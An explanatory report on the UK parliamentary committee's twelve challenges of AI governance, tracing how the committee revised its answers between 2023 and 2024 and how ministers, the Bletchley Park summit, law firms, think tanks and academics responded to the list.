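# How Greg Clark's twelve challenges of AI governance were received and used

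## The twelve challenges and how the committee revised them

The twelve challenges of AI governance are problems that a committee of British MPs believed any system for governing artificial intelligence must address. They include biased outputs, copyright and the possibility that AI threatens human life. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee first listed them on 31 August 2023 in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the interim report of its inquiry. Its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May 2024, proposed an answer to each challenge. The list has come to be known by the name of Greg Clark, a Conservative MP and former business secretary, who chaired the committee when both reports were published and spoke for it in public.

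### The committee and its evidence

A select committee is a group of backbench MPs that checks the work of government. Each department has one in the House of Commons, with up to eleven members who choose their own inquiries, take evidence and publish recommendations. Ministers usually have 60 days to reply, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, but they don't have to follow the recommendations. The Institute for Government's *Select committees*, an explainer from a London think tank, adds that replies often come late, and that chairs try to get unanimous support for a report because it helps the report win support across parties.

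The House had reserved the committee's chair for a Conservative, and Clark won it in October 2022 as the only candidate, according to UK Parliament. Times Higher Education reported that he had already held the post from January 2020 to July 2022. The committee's other members were five Conservatives, four Labour MPs and one MP from the Scottish National Party.

The minutes support attributing the list to the whole committee rather than to its chair. On 19 July 2023 Clark and seven colleagues, three of them Labour, agreed all 124 paragraphs of the interim report with no recorded vote. There is less evidence of cross-party support for the answers in the final report, which five members, all Conservatives, approved on 23 May 2024, a week before Parliament dissolved. Clark was not among them, and Stephen Metcalfe took the chair. The absent members may well have agreed with the whole report, but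 the minutes do not record their views.

The inquiry had opened on 20 October 2022. City A.M.'s *Government committee launches inquiry to regulate AI in the UK* reported that Clark was then concerned about whether the existing regulatory system suited a world of AI. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* gives the deadline for written evidence as 25 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, so evidence that met the deadline was written before the chatbot made AI a household subject. The committee also accepted later submissions and published more than 100 in all.

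By the time of the interim report, the committee had also questioned 24 witnesses, including AI researchers, executives from Google and Microsoft, teachers, a trade union leader and a police intelligence director. It questioned nine more before the final report, bringing the total to 33. All nine came from regulators or government, among them the chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Members also visited Boston, Washington and Brussels. In the public hearings, mostly outsiders described the problems, and the committee then heard from people responsible for governing AI before it wrote its answers.

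### Problems and principles

The government already had a plan when the list came out. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the AI White Paper, ministers named five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the case
- fairness
- accountability, backed by proper governance
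- a way for people to contest AI decisions and get redress

Existing regulators would apply these principles within their own fields. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and would not give the principles legal force at first, because they feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation. They expected to require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles later, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without this duty.

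A principle describes how any AI system, or the people running it, ought to behave, while a challenge is something that is going wrong or could. Some of the twelve challenges correspond to principles. Bias, which the interim report illustrates with recruitment software that links women's names with traditionally female jobs, corresponds to fairness, and the black box challenge corresponds to transparency. Other challenges have no matching principle. Holding a hospital or a bank to all five principles doesn't help a regulator decide how university researchers should get computing power, or what an AI company owes a musician whose songs it trained on. Government has to settle these questions, which concern markets and property.

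Clark himself made this contrast on the day of publication, calling the challenges "much more concrete", as Newton reported in *Government urged to address AI 'risks' to avoid 'spooking' public* (2023). He was right in that anyone can go down the list and ask whether ministers have dealt with each item. But naming a problem does not define what would count as solving it. For example, the committee told policymakers to manage the disruption of jobs without describing what well-managed disruption would look like. The committee also did not want the list to replace the principles. It called the reliance on existing regulators a sensible start and added its own requests, including an AI bill.

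In condensed form, these were the problems of August 2023 and the answers of May 2024:

| Challenge | The problem, August 2023 | The answer, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can create or prolong biases that society finds unacceptable | Developers and deployers must reduce the effects of biased data, not merely admit to it |
| Privacy | AI can identify people and use their personal information in ways the public does not want | Privacy and data protection rules must keep up with AI's capability and strike the right balance |
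| Misrepresentation | AI can produce material that deliberately falsifies a person's behaviour, opinions or character | Hold to account both those who misrepresent others and those who let it pass |
| Access to data | The most powerful AI needs very large datasets, and few organisations hold them | A competitive industry and research base depends on access to well-managed data |
| Access to compute | Powerful AI needs computing power that few organisations have | A competitive industry and research base depends on wider access to compute |
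| Black box | Some models cannot explain their results, which makes transparency rules hard to meet | Accept that some models will stay unexplainable, and check their outputs |
| Open source | Open code may aid transparency and innovation; closed code may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate | Ask whether the market is diverse and competitive enough, not whether models are open or closed |
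| Intellectual property and copyright | Some AI uses other people's content, so policy must establish and enforce their rights | Government should broker a licensing framework for training on copyrighted work |
| Liability | When third parties do harm with AI, policy must settle whether developers or providers are liable | Government and regulators can help to decide this, not only the courts |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs, and policymakers must anticipate and manage it | Education is the main tool |
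| International coordination | AI is global, so building the rules for it must be an international effort | A global regime may be neither realistic nor desirable, though cooperation has benefits |
| Existential risk | Some people see a major threat to human life; if they may be right, governance must protect national security | Do not ignore the risk, but concentrate policy and regulation on the present |

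The answers vary widely in how far they commit anyone. In the two on access, the committee said little more than that access matters, although the final report adds firmer detail: a National Data Bank that could hold anonymised public data, including some from the NHS and the BBC, and a study of whether to build a National Compute Cluster. The committee wanted independent testing for bias before deployment and regular disclosure modelled on company pay gap reports. It went furthest on copyright, where it expected AI developers to pay a settlement for past infringements and thought a new authority would probably have to run the licensing scheme, with the government imposing a deal if the two sides could not reach one.

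Most of these answers follow from the problem as the committee had first put it. Three do not.

### From explaining models to testing them

In 2023 the committee saw the problem with "black box" models as a lack of explanation: nobody can follow how they get from input to output. Some witnesses to the interim report wanted policymakers to challenge such models. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, called it "a counsel of despair" to suppose that future models must be black boxes, and said society should demand systems that show more of their working. Andrew Hopkins, who ran the drug-discovery company Exscientia, said its models were not black boxes and that science depends on connecting a prediction to the data behind it.

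The committee also heard arguments against requiring AI tools to be explainable. Citing the law firm Burges Salmon, it noted that the better a model performs, the harder it tends to be to explain. A group of clinicians and researchers in Birmingham argued that other parts of medicine are already fairly opaque, and that explanation is desirable but should not be required of a tool that has proved safe and effective.

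By May 2024 the committee had settled on a position close to the Birmingham one. It told regulators to prioritise testing a model's outputs, while still trying to find out how the model produced them. Such testing does not require seeing a model's reasoning. For example, a regulator who cannot trace why a recruitment tool rejected somebody can still feed it thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. Clark gave much the same reason in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's statement on the final report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. He said that biases might not be visible in how a model was built, so testers should look for unacceptable consequences.

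This is sensible, but the committee claimed more than its evidence supports. It wrote that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable". The expert paper it quoted, written for the AI summit in Seoul that month, said only that researchers *currently* cannot explain them in terms humans understand. The committee also did not answer Shadbolt's objection.

Output testing also helps individuals less than groups. It can show that a tool treats women worse on average without giving a rejected applicant an explanation they could contest. The committee wanted trained humans to review algorithmic decisions about things like jobs and insurance, and it wanted the people affected to have a right to challenge those decisions. But in the summary of the same final report, it warned that a model may be too powerful and complex for the person meant to oversee it, and it never reconciled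 that warning with its call for human review.

### Doubts about a global regime

In 2023 the committee wrote that building the rules for AI "must be an international undertaking". Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, had told it that countries should agree on harmonised principles because they face very similar problems. Nine months later the committee was "unconvinced" that a global governance regime was either realistic or desirable.

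The reversal is smaller than it looks, because the committee had never asked for a single world regime and had accepted in its interim report that governments might meet the challenges in different ways. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had already told MPs that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency was a long way off. But the committee's attitude to divergence did change. In 2023 it mostly worried that European or American rules would become the default before Britain had any of its own. In 2024 it thought some differences between regimes were inevitable, and possibly a sign of healthy economic competition.

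Its evidence supports the "realistic" half of the verdict. G42, a leading AI developer in the United Arab Emirates, said in December 2023 that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers to protect its links with American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. With states and companies choosing sides like this, a common regime was very unlikely.

The case that common regulation is not *desirable* is much weaker. The committee offered little beyond the benefits of competition and Britain's interest in keeping a distinct approach, and in answering this challenge it did not consider whether competing regulators might undercut one another on safety. It still wanted international work on safety. In the week it approved the final report, 27 nations at the Seoul summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose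 models). The committee hoped future summits would continue the dialogue about risks and the sharing of good practice, so long as they did not lead to common regulation.

### Existential risk as a security matter

The committee at first took no side on the threat to human life. The interim report cites Ian Hogarth, the head of the government's AI taskforce, who warned that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, who complained that talk of superhuman machines crowds out every other discussion. Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange, two policy researchers, described nearer-term dangers, such as new biological weapons or the weakening of nuclear deterrence. The committee itself said that if the threat was possible, governance had to protect national security.

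By November 2023, when the government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Clark tended to emphasise AI's present challenges. As the summit closed, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published his comment under a headline that called for near-term challenges to receive the same urgency as frontier risks.

In its May 2024 answer, the committee turned that preference into a division of labour. It said regulators should attend to "here-and-now impacts", while the national security apparatus should take the main responsibility for existential risk, with support from the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. If the danger began to look more acute, governments should discuss it at international meetings such as the safety summits.

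The 2023 wording also mentioned national security, but the instruction to regulators to leave the matter largely alone is new. The committee justified it by endorsing the White Paper's view that existential risks are "high impact but low probability", which it said "appears to be accurate". One paragraph earlier in the final report, it had quoted the Seoul experts as finding no consensus on how likely such risks are or when they might arrive. That disagreement is a reason to be unsure of the probability and doesn't show that it is low. The division of labour may still be a good one, since a medicines or financial regulator is badly placed to judge whether humanity could lose control of AI, but the committee did not make that argument.

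### A "starter for ten"

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee acknowledged that its work was provisional. In 2023 it wrote that the best responses to the challenges were "not always—at this stage—obvious", and it took this as a reason to speed up policy thinking. It launched the list in *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed* and left its final recommendations for later. Clark would not rank the challenges, telling Newton that they "all have to be addressed together", and this refusal later drew criticism.

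The committee called its 2024 recommendations a "starter for ten", a British quiz-show phrase for a first attempt, but said that all twelve challenges still applied. A government could therefore reject every recommendation and still work from the committee's list of challenges.

The committee also wrote at the start of its final report that, since August 2023, debates over how to regulate AI had "often centred around" the twelve challenges. The only source it cited for this was its own interim report. The claim would be hard to disprove, because the list covers most of what people argue about in AI policy, and several of those arguments are older than the list. In February 2023, six months before the committee named copyright as a challenge, ministers withdrew a proposed copyright exception for text and data mining after protests from the creative industries. The White Paper covered bias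 and privacy that March. Evidence of the list's influence would have to show a minister, regulator or lawyer taking it up or acting differently because of it.

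## How the Conservative government and the Bletchley summit responded

One test of the list's influence on ministers is whether they accepted the requests that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee attached to it. The committee made four main requests in its interim report. It wanted government policy to address each of the twelve challenges, and the challenges to form the basis for discussion at that autumn's international AI safety summit. It asked for a "tightly-focussed" AI bill in the next King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the laws a government plans for the coming session of Parliament. It also asked for a regulatory gap analysis, a review of whether existing regulators have the legal powers and resources to deal with AI.

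By February 2024 ministers had refused the bill and promised the gap analysis. They had also agreed with the twelve challenges, but neither their policy nor the summit followed the list.

| Request | Reply | Outcome by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy should address each of the twelve challenges | Ministers agreed with the twelve and described work already under way | Some challenges got an answer, but ministers kept the White Paper's structure |
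| The twelve should form the basis for discussion at the summit | The organisers concentrated on frontier AI and gave some time to bias and other social harms | The list did not set the agenda |
| An AI bill in the November 2023 King's Speech | Ministers expected to legislate eventually but did not want to rush | No bill |
| A gap analysis of regulators, including their powers | In December ministers preferred a continuous, informal process | A written promise to review gaps in powers, with no date |

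The usual 60-day period for a reply ended on 30 October. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the formal government response appeared on 16 November, after both the summit and the King's Speech. Ministers had therefore settled two of the four requests before answering any in writing.

### A summit about frontier AI

Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, almost three months before the committee published its list. He said then that countries and companies would agree how to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI". Delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November and spent most of their time on frontier AI.

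Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, explained this choice to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, as recorded in its *Oral evidence* (2023). He said OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. He said nobody, including the companies building these models, could predict what they would be able to do, so governments needed to test them before release for dangers such as help with a biological attack.

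Emran Mian, the senior civil servant in charge of digital technologies at the science department, gave a domestic reason. He thought existing regulators could already deal with most harms from everyday uses of AI, but the government was less able to assess the most advanced models. If he was right, a summit on all twelve challenges would have spent much of its time on problems that domestic regulators could handle.

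Some of the twelve challenges did come up. Researchers from the new AI Safety Institute showed delegates that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class. Clifford told Clark that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk, but that governments still disagreed about this. He also said that questions about open-source models and the industry's concentration in a few companies were unsettled. None of this is evidence that Clark's list shaped the agenda. Neither official mentioned it in a hearing of 103 questions, and anyone planning a summit on AI would have run into these arguments.

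The summit's format was also close to what the committee had wanted, which was invitations for as many countries as possible and a separate forum for democracies. The organisers included China in the broad discussions and reserved one session on the second day for like-minded countries. But Clifford said they had decided on this early, and Sunak had already talked of bringing together "like-minded countries" in July, before the committee agreed its report.

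Clark praised the summit as it closed. But in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), he also pointed out that existential risk from frontier AI was "just one" of his twelve challenges. He said that near-term challenges such as biased systems, faked speech, the exposure of personal data and the choice between open and proprietary models needed an equally urgent response.

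Clark was right about the summit's priorities, but it is harder to fault the organisers for them. Clifford said they had to keep the declaration fairly general to find common ground among 28 countries, including the United States and China. A two-day meeting of so many countries was a poor place to settle copyright or liability. Clark's criticism applies more strongly to what ministers did at home.

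### Agreement with the twelve challenges

In the government response of 16 November, ministers responded to nine of the committee's recommendations in turn and said they agreed with the twelve challenges, according to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. They linked many of the challenges, including bias, liability and copyright, to frontier AI or foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many different tasks. They then listed what they had done so far, such as hosting the summit and setting up the AI Safety Institute. *AI Governance Update*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that ministers promised more emphasis on digital skills in schools and more retraining for adults, which relates to the employment challenge.

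Neither firm describes a separate plan for each of the twelve challenges. Bristows thought much of the response repeated earlier government statements. Ministers could easily agree with the list, since few people would deny that bias or copyright is a challenge, and agreeing did not commit them to a policy.

Connecting everyday harms with frontier AI also let ministers present their work for Bletchley as an answer to the committee, but that answer is only partly convincing. At the 8 November hearing, Clark had read from draft American rules on how federal agencies use AI, which covered screening tenants, predicting reoffending and catching students who cheat, among other uses. A tool that scores tenants can be biased without containing a frontier model, and testing the newest models before release will not reveal that bias.

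Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to record how they use algorithms. Clark said they had produced only six reports under it in more than a year. Mian didn't dispute the number and accepted that there was more to do.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a second chance to use the list in February 2024, when it replied to the public consultation on the White Paper. It arranged the reply around regulators, developers of the most capable systems and international partners, and then went through the consultation questions. Several of the twelve challenges appear under these headings. For example, the reply has a section on legal responsibility for AI, and ministers promised to keep working on discrimination, electoral interference and intellectual property. They also pointed to more than £1.5 billion committed to public supercomputers in 2023, which bears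 on access to compute.

Although a reply to a consultation naturally follows the consultation's questions, this one was also the government's main statement of AI policy that winter, and ministers organised it around their own framework. They had accepted the committee's description of the problems but had not adopted its twelve challenges as a plan of work.

### Why ministers refused a bill

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's case for a bill was mostly about timing. The session that began in November 2023 was the last before a general election, and the committee thought that if a bill missed that session, new legislation was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the White Paper. The committee also feared that foreign rules would become the default, and it pointed to the EU's data protection law, GDPR, which had proved difficult to depart from once established.

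Ministers expected to introduce the White Paper's "due regard" duty when parliamentary time allowed, and the committee asked them to make that time available. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, calls the proposed bill "modest" because it would essentially have put the government's own principles into law.

The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. The next day Mian told the committee that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, was already taking action over AI. Mian said the law was changing anyway, because Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection.

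Clifford added that AI usually changes the scale of a harm rather than its kind. A medicine has to be safe whether a person or a machine designed it, so the medicines regulator may need new skills but does not need new powers. He made an exception for the most general and capable models. He also warned against the European approach, which in his view tried to anticipate everything that could go wrong, even at a two-person company.

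Donelan, the technology secretary, gave her reasons in the Commons on 9 November, when Clark asked her to think again. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records her saying that the government first had to understand the risks and could do a lot without legislation. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records further reasons she gave on 13 December. A law takes about a year to pass, she said, and the next models would arrive within six months, so a voluntary agreement on testing was faster. She also feared stifling innovation, and said that some EU member states had the same fear about their own AI Act. But she accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

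Clark then asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's principles would stifle innovation. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone.

This exchange shows the weakest point in her argument. The narrow duty that the committee wanted didn't depend on knowing what the next frontier models would do, though that uncertainty was a reasonable ground for delaying detailed rules for them. Ministers had published the principles nine months earlier, and a bill didn't rule out voluntary testing in the meantime.

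In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave a more relevant reason. It said that keeping the principles out of statute left room to adapt while the department was still setting up the system. Many people who answered the consultation saw benefits in a legal duty, but some of them accepted this point.

The department also made a case for future binding rules on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose AI. Ministers were therefore moving towards a law on frontier AI, whereas the committee had asked for a law on the regulators that oversee other AI.

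Support for legislation may have been weakening within the committee too. At the November hearing Stephen Metcalfe, one of its Conservative members, doubted that there was still "complete agreement" on the need for legislation. He recalled a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology telling the committee that almost all the necessary regulation already existed.

### Whether the committee caused the gap analysis

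Clark questioned the government's confidence that regulators had enough powers. He told Mian it would be a "bizarre" coincidence if AI had changed so much and no regulator needed its powers adjusted. He gave the example of deepfakes, which the committee had listed under misrepresentation, and asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop them from disrupting an election. Mian did not know, but said the government would address the question in its reply to the White Paper consultation.

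Clark put the question to a Cabinet Office minister a week later, on 15 November, as Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023) records. The minister expressed confidence in a "defending democracy taskforce" and an election cell, and offered a meeting, according to the transcript on the debates website Parallel Parliament. LBC's *‘Robust mechanisms’ will fight AI deepfakes before election, minister says* reports that Donelan told MPs her department was working with social media companies on the problem.

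That month Byline Times (2023) reported that the Electoral Commission could neither punish misinformation nor take it down. The report supports Clark's argument for checking what powers regulators had, since the department had told MPs that regulators needed no new powers without knowing what the Commission could do. It does not prove that the Commission needed more power, because Parliament may have good reasons for keeping an election regulator away from political speech.

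Clark also wrote to Donelan about AI governance on 10 November, and she replied on 24 November, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. At the December hearing, the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked her whether the gap analysis had begun. She said that the government had not done one "as formally" as the committee wanted, because the results could be out of date within months, and that officials were instead talking to regulators all the time.

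Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, said these conversations were systematic and covered powers as well as skills. Some regulators at first thought they might need new powers but changed their minds as they learned more. Clark, who had the Covid pandemic in mind, wanted the department to share its analysis and keep it up to date.

In the February paper the department promised to "analyse and review potential gaps in existing regulatory powers and remits". It also offered regulators £10 million to build up their skills and asked 14 bodies, not including the Electoral Commission, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April.

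In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, Clark welcomed the promise of a regulatory gap analysis. He noted that the committee had called for one in August and was pleased that it "will now take place", but he did not say that the committee had brought it about. He promised to consider in the final report how well the government's approach met the twelve challenges.

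The government was probably already moving this way. In their March 2023 White Paper, ministers had listed "gap analysis" among the tasks of a new central team, although they described it as a way to respond to new technology and did not mention legal powers. They had also planned to assess within six months whether the main regulators could apply the principles. Outsiders were asking for similar things. Computer Weekly reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had done its own gap analysis in July 2023 and found "large swathes" of the economy unregulated or only partly regulated. Many people who answered the consultation also warned of gaps between regulators.

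The committee added an explicit demand to look at powers, and its members pressed the point at two hearings. Between December and February the government went from defending an informal process to making a written commitment. The committee probably helped turn work already under way into a public promise, though some version of the review would probably have happened without it.

Official replies cannot show whether the committee influenced ministers, because they record what ministers accepted or refused but seldom why. Showing that the committee caused the gap analysis would require drafts of the February paper from before and after the hearings, or an official's account of why the government promised the analysis. The refusal of the bill is easier to interpret, since ministers heard the committee's case several times and did not change course.

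## How lawyers, academics and think tanks used and judged the list

Journalists and law firms widely reprinted the twelve challenges in the weeks after August 2023. Far fewer people evaluated the list, and fewer still used it for analysis.

### Reprints and misreadings

Much of the first coverage followed the press notice, in which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee announced "twelve essential challenges". Mann (2023), in *MPs identify 12 AI governance challenges*, repeated the phrase on a television trade site that day and copied out the list. The Society for Computers and Law did much the same in *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023). Boston Global Forum, a think tank in the United States, reprinted the wording in *Commons committee sets 12 challenges for AI governance* and sent readers to the committee's website for the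 rest. Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report* (2023) added only that many of the challenges were relevant to health technology companies.

The list was easy to reuse because the committee had written a plain sentence or two for each challenge. Editors could copy these without agreeing with them.

Some outlets emphasised one challenge. Cozier's (2023) *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI* put the last one on the list in its headline, although the committee had not taken a position on whether the threat was real. The news site TechRound also opened with the possible danger to human life. PoliticsHome's *Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI* led with Clark's call for legislation and summarised ten of the twelve challenges. It left out access to compute and the black box challenge, which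 the committee later called perhaps the most far-reaching of all.

Most law firms' notes on the report, written to tell clients which rules might change, summarised the list without judging it. CMS's *Governing AI in the UK* restates the twelve challenges and describes the White Paper's five principles at greater length, but does not discuss which challenges the principles would deal with.

A few readers mistook the committee's list for the government's. Myerson Solicitors' *UK AI Regulation* (2023) has "Government Report" in its title, and Digital Health's headline makes the same mistake. Lewis Silkin's *The 12 challenges of AI governance* (2023) describes the committee as part of the UK government, and the firm therefore wrongly took the list as "a strong indication" that ministers were moving towards a more comprehensive regime. Ministers later refused the AI bill that the committee wanted.

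By the following June, the firm described the committee's role correctly but was less interested in the list. In Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable* (2024), the instruction to address the twelve challenges is one of ten one-line recommendations. Four of the other nine come from the committee's answers on bias, misrepresentation, black boxes and copyright, so a lawyer looking for possible new duties found more in those answers than in the list. The firm also remarked that "yet another report" was asking the government to act while the EU was finishing its AI Act.

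### Commentators who had given evidence

Several of the people who publicised the list had contributed to the inquiry. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property researcher at Brunel University, had spoken to the committee about copyright and the creative industries. On the day of publication, she listed all twelve challenges in *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, but discussed only the copyright one.

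The law firm DLA Piper covered the report on its blog, Technology's Legal Edge, and said that two of its contacts on AI, Coran Darling and Tim Clement-Jones, had given evidence. Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired a House of Lords committee on AI, had strong views on the subject before the list came out. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, recounts that he told the Lords the government's approach would amount to "toothless exhortation" by regulators.

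The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took the point that better models tend to be harder to explain from evidence submitted by Burges Salmon, another law firm. Whittaker's (2023) summary of the committee's report for the firm, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, then repeated the point as part of the committee's black box challenge. Anyone who found the claim in both the report and the summary might count one source as two.

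Bosher and both firms disclosed that they had taken part, and their involvement doesn't make their comments wrong. But they had a professional reason to read the report whatever it contained, so their comments are weak evidence that the list reached new people.

### Praise for the list, and its use in analysis

The clearest endorsement came in July 2024 from *Government policy on AI* (Hawes and Hall, 2024), a University of Southampton paper advising the incoming government on what to prioritise. Ben Hawes, a technology policy consultant, worked on the government's 2017 review of AI as a civil servant. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, has advised the government and sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

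They wrote that the list "works well as a high level description of challenges" for government, and that most of the challenges would need continuing attention. They accepted that any reader might want to "refine some, add a couple, or combine others". They thought the committee's categories were perhaps more useful to a new government than its individual ideas, and that its reports should form a good part of officials' briefing to ministers.

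Hawes and Hall then used all twelve challenges as a frame for analysis, which few others had done. For each one, they summarised what the committee now recommended and often added a comment. On bias, they liked the comparison with company pay gap reports but warned that thresholds and definitions could be hard to establish. This difficulty is real because companies can all calculate a pay gap in the same way, whereas a recruitment tool and a facial recognition system may be biased in quite different ways, and somebody has to decide how much bias is too much.

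On misrepresentation, they checked what had happened to the committee's requests. The bill that would have criminalised making sexually explicit deepfakes without consent had fallen when Parliament dissolved, and the public awareness campaign the committee wanted had not happened. On employment, they pointed out that a government's response to automation depends partly on how far it thinks the state should step in when markets change.

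Clark's list helped Hawes and Hall show where each problem stood, but it left out some issues they cared about. They discussed the use of AI in public services separately because none of the twelve challenges covers it. They ended by suggesting that the greatest challenge might be preparing many parts of the public sector for AI at once, which is also missing from the list.

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin also went through all twelve challenges, treating them as an agenda under the heading "The new government should start here". Its note mostly summarises the committee's answers, with some comment. The committee had said that harmonising rules for its own sake should *not* be the goal of international talks, but the firm's summary mistakenly leaves out the "not".

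DLA Piper was enthusiastic too, calling the twelve "Herculean challenges". It added remarks or questions to half of them, asking, for example, whether anyone can design an unbiased system when people are biased themselves, and how to stop the cost of computing power from widening the gap between rich and poor users of technology. These are good questions, but the firm didn't try to answer them. It also wrongly expected the twelve to form the basis of many discussions at Bletchley Park.

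### Think tanks, the Lords and scholars

The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Institute for Government and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for data science and AI, do not appear to have published a judgement on the twelve challenges, though they might have been expected to. The Ada Lovelace Institute had helped to supply the list's contents. The committee cited the institute's evidence on access to data and on liability, and questioned Michael Birtwistle, one of its associate directors, about privacy and police facial recognition.

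Ritchie and colleagues' history for the Centre for the Governance of AI mentions a 2016 Commons committee report on robotics and AI and a 2018 Lords committee report. Its account of 2022 to 2024 covers the White Paper, Bletchley and the reply to the consultation, but leaves out the twelve challenges. The omission isn't surprising, because they were mainly interested in whether Britain would regulate the development of the most advanced models, and Clark's committee had asked for a law about existing regulators. But it does suggest that these specialists did not see the list as a turning point.

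The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was working on AI at the same time but framed the subject differently. Its *Large language models and generative AI* describes an inquiry into how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might develop over three years. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the peers concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. They wanted it to do more to pursue opportunities while dealing with near-term risks to security and society.

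This resembles Clark's complaint after Bletchley, but two committees watching the same government could easily have made it independently. The evidence of borrowing is clearer in the other direction, because the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report cited the Lords report when discussing both black boxes and open-source models.

Academics have also cited the committee. *Thorns and Algorithms* (2024), a paper that takes inspiration from giraffes and acacia trees to discuss the problems of generative AI, lists the final report as reference 76. This shows that the report had reached researchers outside British politics within about two months of publication.

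A citation like this shows that the list circulated, but it doesn't show that the author agreed with it unless the author says so, as Hawes and Hall did. It is even weaker evidence that the list had an effect, because someone writing in 2024 about bias, privacy or the dominance of a few technology companies need not have got the idea from the twelve challenges. Ritchie and colleagues record that the 2016 Commons report had raised bias and that the 2018 Lords report dealt with all three.

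### A checklist without priorities

Direct criticism of the list is scarce. The harshest came from two readers who commented under Bosher's post. One thought the report read "like the results of a Google search" and complained that it ignored surveillance, financial trading, the courts, weapons and the teaching of young children. That complaint was partly unfair, since most of the report's privacy section was about police facial recognition and a separate section covered education.

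The other reader called the report "general to the point of hollowness" and gave the example of privacy, where the committee had said so little about data protection law and the commercial use of personal data. That criticism is fairer, because the privacy section is almost entirely about policing. The committee partly made up for this in 2024, when it reported the Information Commissioner's evidence on the legal duties of companies that develop and train AI.

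Both readers complained about a lack of depth. A more serious objection is that the list sets no priorities, though no lawyer or academic appears to have published that objection in any detail. Clark had declined to rank the challenges, so a minister with time for one bill, or money for one new programme, could not tell from the list whether to begin with liability, computing power or deepfakes.

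In 2023 the committee had a good reply to this criticism. It was making an early survey and did not claim to know the best responses. Such a survey is useful if it keeps policymakers from overlooking something important, and ranking problems before anyone understands them well can do harm if the ranking is wrong.

The reply is weaker for the final report, in which the committee was proposing answers. But by then the committee had also begun to rank the challenges. It called the black box "perhaps the most far-reaching" challenge, and Clark called it "overarching" in the notice UK Parliament issued with the report. The committee also told regulators to put present harms before existential risk, which Gilbert + Tobin took to mean that the other eleven challenges came before the twelfth.

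The black box challenge is the most far-reaching, but not necessarily the most urgent. It makes other challenges harder because, if nobody can tell how a model reached a decision, it is harder to find bias or decide who is liable for the result. The committee could have used such connections to decide which challenges to address first, but it did not, and ten of the twelve remained unranked relative to each other.

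### Access to data against payment for copyright

A minister would still not know what to do when the committee's answers favour different sides, as they do on training data. Suppose a British start-up wants to train a language model on books, news articles and broadcasts. The committee's answer on access to data favoured companies like this one. The committee worried that a small group of leading developers was benefiting from data that others could not get, and it wanted the competition regulator to act against abuses of market power. It also suggested the National Data Bank, an idea close to one from Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. But in its answer on copyright, the committee wanted developers to pay for licences to the works they train on.

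These two aims are often compatible. A government department can release its own statistics without taking anything from a novelist, and a licence gives a developer lawful access to work it could not otherwise use safely. But the aims conflict over price. If a licence for a large news archive costs several million pounds, a leading developer can afford it and a start-up probably can't, so paying publishers generously could strengthen the companies whose dominance worried the committee. A low price fixed by law would help the start-up at the publishers' expense.

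The committee settled part of this conflict. It objected to letting developers have "unlimited, free use of copyrighted material", so it did not want start-ups to get data by taking work without permission. But it didn't say whether small companies should pay less than large ones, how to set the price, or how licensing would fit with the copyright exception for non-commercial research, which had existed since 2014.

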